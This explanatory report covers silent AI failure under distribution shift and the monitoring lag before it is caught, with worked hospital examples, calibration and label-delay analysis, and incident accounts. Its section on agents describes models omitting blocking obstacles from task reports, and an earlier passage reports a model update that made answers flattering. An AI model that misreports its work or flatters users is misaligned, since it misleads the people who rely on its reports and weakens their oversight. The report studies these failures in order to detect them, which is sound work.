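# Silent failure under distribution shift and the delay in detecting it in safety-critical AI

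## What silent failure and monitoring lag are

An AI system can become less reliable while its answers still look normal. Silent failure is the usual name for a rise in harmful errors that produces no error message, crash or other sign that the operator sees. It often results from distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data the model receives in use. Monitoring lag is the time from the start of such a failure to the action that stops its harm, and it can last weeks or months.

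In a hypothetical hospital, a model estimates each inpatient's risk of sudden deterioration, and nurses check more often on patients whose score passes a threshold. One input is the blood level of lactate, which tends to rise in seriously ill people. A supplier then updates the laboratory software, and tests still in progress, which used to reach the model as blanks, now reach it as zeros. The model itself hasn't changed, and it still returns a score between 0 and 1 for every patient. But it treats a zero as a very low lactate level, and doctors order the test mostly for patients they are worried about, so scores drop for many of the people who most need watching.

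*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from a working group at the UK medicines regulator, describes a retrospective evaluation of an AI system for breast screening. A software update to the mammography machine had subtly altered the images, and the rate at which women were due for recall tripled, although the AI model had not changed. Hospital data systems can cause the same problem when they adopt revised data standards, and *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that correcting the technical error is sometimes enough to restore a model's performance.

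### Crashes, single errors and silent trials

In a silent failure, staff go on acting on the model's scores. If the update had crashed the model instead, they would have found an empty column on their screens and gone back to working without it. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) calls silent failure in hospitals "silent performance degradation". Predictions keep coming, but the inputs and outputs no longer match their clinical meaning.

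*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures of AI systems by how long they take to be noticed. An immediate failure triggers an alert within minutes, a delayed one comes to light within hours or days, and a silent one surfaces weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent. This is at best a rough guide to how common silent failure is under distribution shift. The incidents come from court documents, regulatory filings and published postmortems, so failures that never came to light are missing. Bajaj's examples also extend well beyond distribution shift and include the British Post Office's faulty accounting software.

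Wu (2026) ran a personal-assistant system built on large language models. *When Errors Become Narratives* documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in which something in that system had failed while every automated check kept passing. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu left out obvious crashes, so the collection can't show how often failures are silent, and it covers only one system with one operator.

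In this report, silent failure means a rise in a model's error rate that nobody can detect. Some researchers also use the term for a single wrong answer. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) applies it to individual misclassified images, such as a malignant skin lesion that a classifier places deep among the benign ones. Every model in use makes some errors of this kind. If the hospital's model gets 1% of its decisions seriously wrong in an ordinary month, those errors may well go unnoticed, but they aren't a silent failure in this report's sense because the hospital accepted that rate when it adopted the model.

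A silent trial is a safeguard in which researchers run a model on real patients as they arrive but hide the output from clinicians, so that nobody acts on it. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney condition, in infants. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of patients and 0.5 is chance, the model's score fell from 0.90 to 0.50 because of a shift in the data, but no infant's treatment depended on it. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format all differed from the earlier data. After corrections, the score recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, which also exposed a shift that called for new thresholds before the system could influence care.

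### Kinds of shift

Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the data has changed. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome the model has to predict. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a set of data-testing tools, gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime images and then used in heavy fog. Foggy images were rare in training, but the correct label for a lorry in fog is still "lorry".

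**Concept drift** is a change in P(Y|X). If a new guideline lowers the blood-sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes, a patient whose reading falls between the new and old thresholds is now diagnosed as diabetic, even if the reading hasn't changed since last year. A model that learned the old rule misclassifies that patient.

**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the pictures that contain a target and 10% of those that do not. If half the pictures contain a target, 90% of the flags are correct. If only 1% of the pictures contain a target, about 8% of the flags are correct, even though the detector still flags each kind of picture at the same rate.

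These categories overlap. Making targets rarer also changes the chance that a given picture contains one, so P(Y|X) changes along with P(Y). DataEval notes that real events often involve all three shifts at once. The hospital's zeros also fit more than one category. Rotalinti and colleagues would classify a change in measurement as covariate shift, and the recorded inputs have changed while the patients have not. But a recorded zero now means "test in progress", so the relation between the recorded value and the patient's risk has changed too. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, therefore ask whether a shift came from a changed population or from a fault in the pipeline that prepares the data. Either can produce the same change in the numbers, but the remedies differ. The hospital needs to fix its data feed rather than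 retrain the model on the faulty zeros.

A shift is harmful only if it pushes the model's error over an agreed limit; otherwise it is benign. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) formalize this distinction in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. If M₀ is the model's performance before deployment and M₁ is its performance now, the shift is harmful when M₀ − M₁ > τ, where τ is the largest drop the users will tolerate. Statistics can't determine τ, so someone has to decide how many extra missed patients are too many.

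### Measuring whether a model still works

Checking a prediction requires a label, meaning the correct answer or the actual outcome. In the hospital, the label is whether the patient deteriorated. With enough labels, staff can measure two separate properties of the model.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases by risk. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients assigned a 20% risk should deteriorate.

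A model's calibration can fail while its discrimination stays the same. If a fault halves every score, the ranking of patients and the AUROC don't change. But a patient whose true risk is 20% now gets a score of 10%, and nurses who respond only to scores above 15% no longer come. Rotalinti and colleagues make a similar point about covariate shift, which can change how many patients cross a treatment threshold while the model still ranks them correctly. In four AI systems that Kopanitsa followed in clinical use, calibration deteriorated consistently, often before any detectable change in discrimination. A hospital that tracks only AUROC could miss the early part of such a failure.

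### The stages of monitoring lag

Suppose the laboratory update takes effect on day 0, and the share of decisions that are seriously wrong rises from 1% to 3%. Four things then have to happen before the harm stops.

The label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label. It is 14 days here, because the hospital learns whether a patient deteriorated only once staff have completed the record.

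Error counts fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so evidence has to accumulate before a real increase is clear. A tripling of serious errors would show up almost at once if staff could check every decision, but they have time to check only 50 a day. A ten-day sample contains about 15 serious errors instead of the usual 5, which is enough for an alarm. Better statistics can shorten this wait only to a limited extent. Labels take another 14 days to arrive, so the sample is not fully labeled until day 24. Those 24 days are the detection delay, the part of the lag between the onset of the change and the alarm.

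The people in charge have to believe the alarm before they act on it. They suspect that the sample is unusual and ask for a second check, which takes 7 days.

Finally, somebody has to repair the system or switch it off. It takes another 14 days to trace the zeros to the laboratory software, correct the feed and test the result.

The basic account of the harm is a multiplication:

excess errors = decisions per day × rise in error rate × days of lag

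At the hospital's 2,000 decisions a day, a rise of two percentage points in the error rate adds 2,000 × 0.02 = 40 errors a day, or 1,800 over 45 days.

| Stage | Days | Excess errors |
|---|---|---|
| Label delay | 14 | 560 |
| Gathering enough evidence | 10 | 400 |
| Accepting the alarm | 7 | 280 |
| Repair or switch-off | 14 | 560 |
| Whole monitoring lag | 45 | 1,800 |

The model makes 2,700 serious errors in this period, of which 900 would have occurred without the update. Of the 1,800 excess errors, 840 occur after the alarm, and a better detector would not prevent them. Saving a day at any stage prevents 40 errors, whether through faster record-keeping or a manager who answers sooner. In driving automation, the same stages have to fit into seconds.

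Switching the model off on day 31, as soon as staff accept the alarm, would avoid the last 560 excess errors only if nurses working without it do as well as it did before the update. If their rate of serious error is 2%, switching it off avoids 280. The formula also counts errors, not injuries. A nurse may notice that a patient looks ill whatever the score, and one missed patient may die while another recovers without help.

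When the error rate rises gradually, the number of excess errors depends on the average rise over the lag. If the rate climbs in a straight line from 1% to 3% over the 45 days, the average rise is one point and the excess is 900 errors, half as many as if it had jumped to 3% at the start. But a gradual rise will probably take longer to detect because the early change is so small, and while the climb continues, the total excess grows with the square of the lag. At the same slope, a 90-day lag would produce 3,600 excess errors, four times as many.

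Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that gradual drift in medicine might unfold over five to ten years, and abrupt drift within days or weeks. A two-point rise spread evenly over five years would add an average of only about four errors a day during the first year. That would still total about 1,460 errors by the end of the year, nearly as many as the botched update caused.

### Where the concern came from

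Concern about silent failure in AI safety research goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident in their mistakes. They warned that a classifier could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no human would look at the case, and that safety checks that rely on a trained model "may fail silently and unpredictably" on unfamiliar data. They wanted a model in new conditions to perform well often, and to recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask for human input. They also noted that developers usually have plenty of labels during training and few or none afterwards. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) contrasted machine learning systems with ordinary software,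 which one might hope would issue a warning when it meets unexpected inputs.

Safety engineers had been working on a similar problem in hardware for much longer. A valve that should close in an emergency may have seized months ago, and nobody will know until somebody tests it or the emergency comes. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997) defines a dangerous failure as one that could leave a safety system in a hazardous state or unable to do its job. It treats "undetected", "unrevealed" and "covert" as synonyms, all describing hardware faults that tests, operators and normal operation have not exposed.

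Engineers can calculate the probability that a device has failed without anyone noticing. If it fails at a constant rate λ and is tested at intervals of T, this probability grows from zero after each test to about λT just before the next. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) derives an average of λT/2, ignoring repair time. As in the hospital's calculation, the danger is proportional to how long a fault can stay hidden. A valve that fails once in 50 years on average is out of action about 1% of the time if it is tested yearly, and less than 0.1% if it is tested monthly.

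The analogy has limits. The valve calculation assumes random wear at a known rate. A change in the laboratory software is instead what the IEC calls a systematic failure, one with a definite cause in design, operation or procedure, and according to the standard, nobody can accurately predict the rate of such failures. Testing is also harder for the hospital, which has to wait 14 days for its labels, whereas an engineer can close the valve and see at once whether it works.

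## Why a failing model looks healthy

The hospital's model kept running after the laboratory update because zero is a valid input to a formula. Several mechanisms can cause silent failures like this one, and a single failure can involve more than one.

### A valid answer to every input

A classifier computes a score s for each possible answer, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

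p(k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Whatever the network's scores are, the resulting probabilities add up to 1. So a network trained to tell cats from dogs will output something like "dog, 70%" for a chest X-ray. It can't output "neither" unless its developers built in that option. Researchers call the largest of these probabilities the model's confidence.

The software around a model mostly checks format and speed. The hospital's system could confirm that every inpatient has a score between 0 and 1 and that it arrived on time. A badly wrong score could still pass all of these checks. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) describe similar checks at Meta in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, where a rule might require that a person's age is never negative. They consider such rules necessary, but most pipelines already have some and still suffer many data corruptions.

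Bajaj calls it "evaluation blindness" when a system is failing but every measurement looks the same as when it works. The blindness is incidental if a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it, and structural if no available signal could reveal the fault. The hospital's case is incidental, since a daily count of lactate results of zero would have jumped as soon as the update took effect. The distinction is useful, but Bajaj's wider taxonomy is one researcher's classification. One of its six classes is silent by definition, which raises the 53% figure for silent incidents, and the paper's abstract and body give different classes as the silent one.

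### Confidence far from the training data

A model's confidence does not reliably fall when an input is unlike the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that in a very common type of neural network, confidence climbs towards 100% if the input is extreme enough. Staff who send only low-confidence cases to a doctor could therefore miss some of the inputs that differ most from the training data.

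A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network consists of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass a positive input through unchanged. Together, these units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite, though possibly huge, number of regions. Within each region, every class's score is a linear function of the input.

Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx moves outward along a straight line, and once it has crossed its last boundary it stays in the same region for good. From there on, the score for class k is

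s_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are constants for that region. As α grows, the a_k matter less and less, and the gap between the top score and the others widens in proportion to α. Softmax turns the widening gap into a probability that approaches 1. This happens for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have exactly the same v_k, which Hein and colleagues find hard to imagine in a normally trained network.

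With two classes, the confidence depends only on the difference d between the scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A difference of 0.5 gives a confidence of 62%. Ignoring the small constants, making the same input ten times as large raises the difference to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%, but it doesn't make the answer more likely to be right.

Inputs sometimes grow by accident. If a feed of blood glucose readings switches from millimoles per liter to milligrams per deciliter without warning, every value becomes about 18 times as large. The theorem applies when all the inputs are scaled together, so scaling only one column may not have the same effect. It can still put a patient far outside the training data, where the model's confidence means very little.

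The standard way to reduce a classifier's overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant T. The classifier still reaches the same confidence, but on larger inputs. With T = 2, confidence on the tenfold input falls from 99.3% to 92%, while on a hundredfold input it is still practically 100%. A rule that rejects low-confidence cases doesn't help either, because these cases have high confidence.

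Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and an image therefore can't be scaled indefinitely. They tested image classifiers by experiment instead. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and then gave it pictures from other sources. They trained a second network on both photographs and images of random noise, with a target output of 10% for every class on the noise images. For each noise image, the training procedure also searched for the similar image on which the network was most confident, and reduced that confidence. The table gives the average confidence of both networks.

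| Pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

The ordinary network's confidence falls on unfamiliar pictures, but too little to be much use. A threshold that lets through 95% of the familiar photographs also lets through 78% of the house numbers. Training with noise cut that to 12% without reducing accuracy on familiar photographs, but it barely helped with the classrooms and the CIFAR-100 photographs. These look more like the training pictures, just as a mammogram from an updated machine looks much like one from before the update. Training with noise therefore seems least effective for the kind of shift a hospital is most likely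 to meet.

### What later work has repaired

A Bayesian neural network works with a range of plausible weights rather than one fixed set, and averages the predictions they give. Where those predictions disagree, the confidence drops. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that treating only the network's last layer in this way keeps the confidence below 1 however far an input lies from the data. For two classes, the confidence is approximately

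p ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

where m is the average score difference and v is its variance. When the input grows by a factor of α, m grows like α and v like α². The top and bottom of the fraction then grow at the same rate, and z levels off.

The confidence may still level off at a very high value. If m is 0.5α and the standard deviation is also 0.5α, it settles at about 83%. With a standard deviation of 0.1α it settles at 99.97%, which gives no warning. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) removes this weakness by adding a component whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The bottom of the fraction then outgrows the top, and the confidence falls to an even split among the classes. Developers can add the component to a Bayesian network they have already trained, and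 its predictions near the training data barely change.

These guarantees concern inputs very far from the training data. Most real shifts are smaller, and the evidence on those is mixed. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones on 97 altered versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. As the pictures became more corrupted, the older models grew more overconfident. The newer ones had been underconfident on ordinary pictures, and their calibration error fell.

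The newer models' advantage is partly luck. A shift raises confidence relative to accuracy in both generations, but the newer models started out underconfident. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time but only 85% confident. If a shift leaves it right 75% of the time and 78% confident, it has gone from five points underconfident to three points overconfident, so the gap has shrunk. Had its developers first raised its confidence to 90% to match its accuracy, its confidence after the shift might be 83%, a gap of eight points. Hekler and colleagues observed this kind of reversal in EVA, one of the newer models. Under the two most severe levels of corruption, every recalibration method they tried left it worse calibrated than it was without recalibration. Hospitals also cannot count on the newer models' advantage, because the type of network mattered more than its generation on four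 sets of medical images.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result for temperature scaling on satellite images with simulated cloud. The method improved calibration on clear images, but under fairly heavy cloud it raised the average error from 0.400 to 0.403 in models pretrained on satellite data and from 0.241 to 0.251 in general-purpose models.

The broadest comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), is more encouraging. It trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including a change of mammography scanner. Starting from a large pretrained model and averaging the predictions of several models both improved calibration under shift. For single models, the most effective step was to include a few unrelated images in the data used for recalibration. But better calibration under shift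 often meant worse calibration on familiar data. A hospital that makes this trade gets slightly worse probabilities in daily use to protect against a shift that may never happen.

High confidence is therefore poor evidence that a model is still working. Low confidence is more informative, but it doesn't reliably identify new inputs either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a model's uncertainty about an input is different from the input being unfamiliar.

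### Missing and altered data

Clinical records always have gaps, and developers have to decide what to give the model instead. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, that estimated each adult inpatient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) every 15 minutes. Where the record of oxygen delivery was empty, the software entered "room air", meaning the patient was breathing without extra oxygen.

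That is a sensible default as long as staff record oxygen whenever they give it. But if the feed of oxygen records broke, the same default would make patients on high-flow oxygen look like patients who needed none, and their estimated risk would presumably fall. The study reports no such fault, and its clinicians did not see the scores.

Leaving the gap visible also carries some risk, because the fact that a value is missing can help predict the outcome. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate. Doctors order a blood test for the 300 they are most worried about, and 80 of those deteriorate, or 27%. Of the 700 untested patients, 20 deteriorate, or 3%. A model trained on these records can learn that a missing result indicates low risk. If a fault then deletes every result, the model treats all 1,000 patients as untested and puts their average risk at 3% when it is 10%.

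Doctors can cause a similar change without any technical fault. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, points out that once a model is in use and doctors learn which measurements are predictive, they may change which patients they order them for. If they test everybody, having had the test no longer indicates higher risk, but the model still treats it as though it does. Groenwold demonstrated how this can happen using synthetic data, which can't show how often it happens in practice.

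Missing data seems to be more common in practice than developers expect. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* describes installing a Danish model that uses 84 variables to predict whether a patient with chronic lymphocytic leukemia will need treatment or develop an infection within two years. When the team connected it to the health record system, key variables were missing far more often than they expected. They had designed the model to handle missing values and provide a measure of its confidence, and they credit these features with keeping its predictions trustworthy. Missing data need not cause a silent failure if developers plan for it.

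Retraining can make a data fault last longer. Shankar and colleagues explain that engineers at Meta retrain many models every few hours or days on the latest data. If the code that records what people do in a phone app breaks, one input may become blank or turn into −1. The next round of training often starts before engineers can find and fix the bug, so the new model learns from corrupted data. The model then passes an automatic test because the held-back sample used to check its predictions has the same corruption. When somebody repairs the app, performance can drop again because the model has adapted to the broken input.

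Meta's engineers had an alert for this that went off when the share of non-blank values in an input fell by more than 30%, but it produced so many false alarms that they silenced it. Even a well-tuned version would miss an input that had turned into −1, or the hospital's zeros, because neither value is blank. However, Shankar and colleagues note that accuracy usually stays the same when an unimportant input breaks, which is partly why engineers find it hard to decide which faults deserve an alarm.

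### Errors that averages hide

Suppose a model's error rate is 4% for everyone. After a change, the rate in one group, 5% of all cases, jumps to 24%, while the other 95% of cases stay at 4%. The overall rate is now

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 5%

An error rate that has risen sixfold in the group moves the headline figure by a single percentage point.

With 2,000 decisions a day, the group accounts for 100 of them, and its errors rise from 4 to 24 a day. But if staff check a random sample of 50 decisions each day, they will find an average of 2.5 errors instead of 2, and only about two or three of the sampled cases will come from the affected group. Staff would take a long time to notice such a small difference. If the model's error rate for everyone else fell slightly, from 4% to about 2.9%, the overall rate would not change.

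Breaking the figures down by group reveals the failure only if staff choose the right groups. They may well compare men with women and one ward with another, but the affected patients might be those whose blood samples went through a particular analyzer. Every extra division also leaves fewer cases in each group, so each rate becomes less certain.

Relying on a single measure can similarly hide a change. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. An operator who tracked only accuracy would have concluded that the system was stable.

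### Language models and changes by the supplier

A language model's errors are hard to spot because its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer submitted a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to the court's sanctions opinion, the airline's lawyers tried to look up the decisions, couldn't find most of them and told the court so within weeks. Bajaj treats the case as a failure that produced no signal, because the invented decisions looked real, but anyone who tried to look them up could have noticed the problem. The case also involved only one batch of false answers, so it is not a silent failure in the sense used here.

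A language model's error rate can rise without any change on the user's side, because most organizations reach the model through a supplier's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how this happened to its Claude models in August and September 2025. Three bugs overlapped:

| Bug | Introduced | Effect | Main fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
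| Faulty server configuration | August 25 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | September 2 |
| Faulty selection of the next word | August 25–26 | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out of consideration | September 4 and 12 |

The first bug initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model. On August 29 a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server during the episode.

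The harm was uneven because conversations sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. In early August, about one request in 125 in a random sample would have been affected, but an unlucky user could get one poor answer after another. This helps explain why, by Anthropic's account, some users complained while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small groups of users first, but these checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right result. The evaluations were also noisy, and each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware. The word-selection bug could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had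 fixed the underlying cause. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

User complaints revealed the problem. The first ones came in early August and looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The first bug had been active for 30 days when the company started to deploy the fix, which took until September 16 to reach all of its own platforms and Google Cloud. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in its public incident log, marked the incident resolved on September 17. The postmortem doesn't estimate how many answers were wrong, so nobody outside the company can work out the total harm.

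OpenAI had a shorter episode in spring 2025. On April 25, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering and agreeable. It began to withdraw the update on April 28, after reports from users and its own monitoring of the released model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's follow-up account, says the update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. The company did not say what share of conversations the flattery had affected.

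The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this might have weakened the signal that had limited flattery, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. If so, some of the favorable results in the user trial may have come from the flattery. The problem was much easier to see than Anthropic's bugs because it changed the tone of ordinary conversations for many people at once.

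In both cases the companies had changed the system, while the questions people asked were much the same, so neither case was a distribution shift. But a business that builds on such a model may have trouble telling the difference, because the answers get worse while its own code and data stay the same.

### Agents that leave out obstacles

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, such as opening files and running programs, and then reports back. Suppose a manager asks an agent to total the year's sales from twelve monthly files, but the March file is missing. An ordinary program would probably stop with an error message, but an agent can add up the other eleven months and present the result as the annual total. If its report doesn't mention the missing file, the manager has no reason to suspect that anything went wrong.

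OpenAI measured this kind of omission before releasing two new models in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

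OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes models leaving obstacles out of their reports in a section titled "Blocker Deception". These omissions can do the same damage without the intention to mislead that the title suggests. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that the models can often identify an obstacle but don't report it unless told to.

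## How late the correct answers arrive

A hospital can't measure how well its model works today, because today's predictions don't have labels yet. In the laboratory example, labels take 14 days, so the newest prediction that staff can check is 14 days old. A report on the latest 30 days of checkable predictions reaches back 44 days, and the average prediction in it is 29 days old.

Such a report also blends the periods before and after a change. The laboratory update raised the rate of serious errors from 1% to 3% on day 0. Even if staff checked every decision, a 30-day report on day 20 would cover 24 days from before the update and only 6 from after it:

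(24 × 1% + 6 × 3%) / 30 = 1.4%

The reported rate would not reach 3% until day 44. A seven-day report would reach 3% on day 21, but it would be based on fewer cases and fluctuate more.

Staff can't avoid the delay by using only the labels that have already arrived, because bad outcomes often arrive first. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients an average risk of 12% of an adverse event within 30 days, and the 120 events occur at an even pace. After ten days, 40 patients have had an event, but the hospital can't label anyone else event-free until day 30. The event rate among patients with a definite label is therefore 100%. If staff instead count the other 960 as event-free, the rate is 4%, and the model seems to overestimate risk threefold.

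### Typical delays

Part of a label delay is the wait for the outcome itself, and part is the wait for somebody to record or confirm it. Kopanitsa collected typical delays for medical AI systems already in use:

| Use | Faster label | Slower label |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Transfer to intensive care: hours to days | Diagnosis from billing codes or chart review: days to weeks |
| Stroke detection on scans | Specialist's final reading: hours to days | Patient's recovery: days to months |
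| Diabetic eye screening | Specialist's grading: days to weeks | Result of referral: months |

A label that arrives sooner often measures something slightly different from the slower label it replaces. For example, transfers to intensive care depend on hospital policy as well as on how ill patients are, so a change in policy could look like a change in the model's performance.

Better record-keeping can't do much to shorten the wait for correct answers when a prediction covers a long period. The Danish leukemia model mentioned earlier predicts events over two years, so its users must wait two years to confirm that a patient has had none.

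Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, tested how such delays affect an alarm. Their classifier used answers to a survey about mental health in technology workplaces to predict whether a person had sought treatment. They built a simulator from the survey data and, over 20 steps, halved the strength of one relationship in it, between reporting that mental health interfered with work and seeking treatment. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 78% to 69%.

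A detector compared predictions with labels and raised an alarm when precision fell more than five percentage points below its starting value. Lafrance and colleagues assumed 300 predictions a day and 500 per step, so a step lasted about 1.7 days.

| Label delay | First alarm | Approximate day | Predictions made by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Step 6 | 10 | 3,000 |
| One week | Step 10 | 17 | 5,000 |
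| One month | None in 20 steps | – | – |
| One year | None in 20 steps | – | – |

The last two rows look worse than they are because the whole simulation covers about 33 days, so labels that arrive a month late had almost no chance to trigger an alarm. In this setup, a delay in the labels postpones the alarm by the same amount. If the simulation had continued, the detector with month-old labels would have raised the alarm at about step 24, on day 40, after 12,000 predictions. With labels a year late, it would have done so after about 375 days and more than 112,000 predictions.

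The first alarm may also have been partly luck, because precision recovered at step 7 and stayed low only from step 10 on. The delays are assumptions, although Lafrance and colleagues consider a year arguably the most realistic for mental health.

### Four clinical systems over two years

The best direct evidence on how delay and deterioration interact in hospitals comes from a study by Kopanitsa, of the Almazov National Medical Research Centre in St Petersburg. Kopanitsa used existing records to follow four AI systems at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after they went into use. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds during that time, so any change in performance had to come from the conditions around them.

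The study compares three periods: the tests before deployment, the first six months of use, and all use after that. The last two columns of the table give the results in that order.

| System | What it predicts | Label delay | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 24–72 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis in the next 6–12 hours | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
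| C | Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | Adverse outcome within 30 days, from CT or MR scans | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

System B predicts only hours ahead, but its labels take days to arrive. Most of that delay must come from diagnosis and paperwork, which a hospital could speed up. Most of System D's delay is its 30-day prediction window. The shorter end of its delay range presumably applies to patients who have an event early, since confirming that a patient had no event takes the full 30 days.

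The calibration slope measures whether a model's probabilities are too extreme. To calculate it, statisticians convert each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fit a straight line:

log-odds of the observed outcome = a + b × log-odds of the prediction

The slope is b and the intercept is a. A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means that patients' real risks are closer together than the model predicts.

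System A's intercept fell from 0.02 to −0.18 in the first six months and then to −0.36. If each slope and intercept describe one fitted line, a score of 80% meant a real risk of about 74% in the first six months and 65% later. A score of 5% meant a risk of about 6%, then 8%. As with the halved scores in the first section, such a change doesn't affect AUROC.

System A's AUROC changed so little in the first six months after deployment that the change could have been chance. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.81–0.83 before deployment and 0.79–0.82 after. The intervals for the slope, 0.97–1.05 before and 0.82–0.94 after, don't overlap. System B showed the same pattern. When Kopanitsa shortened the early period to three months, the average slope across the four systems had already fallen by 0.08, while the average AUROC had fallen by 0.01, with an interval that reached zero.

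System D is an exception. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 in all, the largest drop of the four, while its calibration slope held up better than the others'. A hospital that tracked the calibration slope instead of AUROC would be slower to understand what had happened to System D, so it needs both measures. Both require labels, so for System C even the more sensitive measure would be at least two weeks out of date.

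### Why missing and late inputs gave earlier warning

Kopanitsa therefore looked at operational telemetry (records of how a system runs), including the share of expected inputs missing when the model made a prediction and how late the data arrived. A hospital can count a missing blood result on the same day, without knowing what later happened to the patient.

In all four systems, calibration was worse in periods when more inputs were missing. For System A, the calibration slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower with a one standard deviation increase in missing inputs, 0.35 lower with the same increase in late data, and 0.05 lower with the same increase in changes to patients' demographics. The last of these is indistinguishable from zero.

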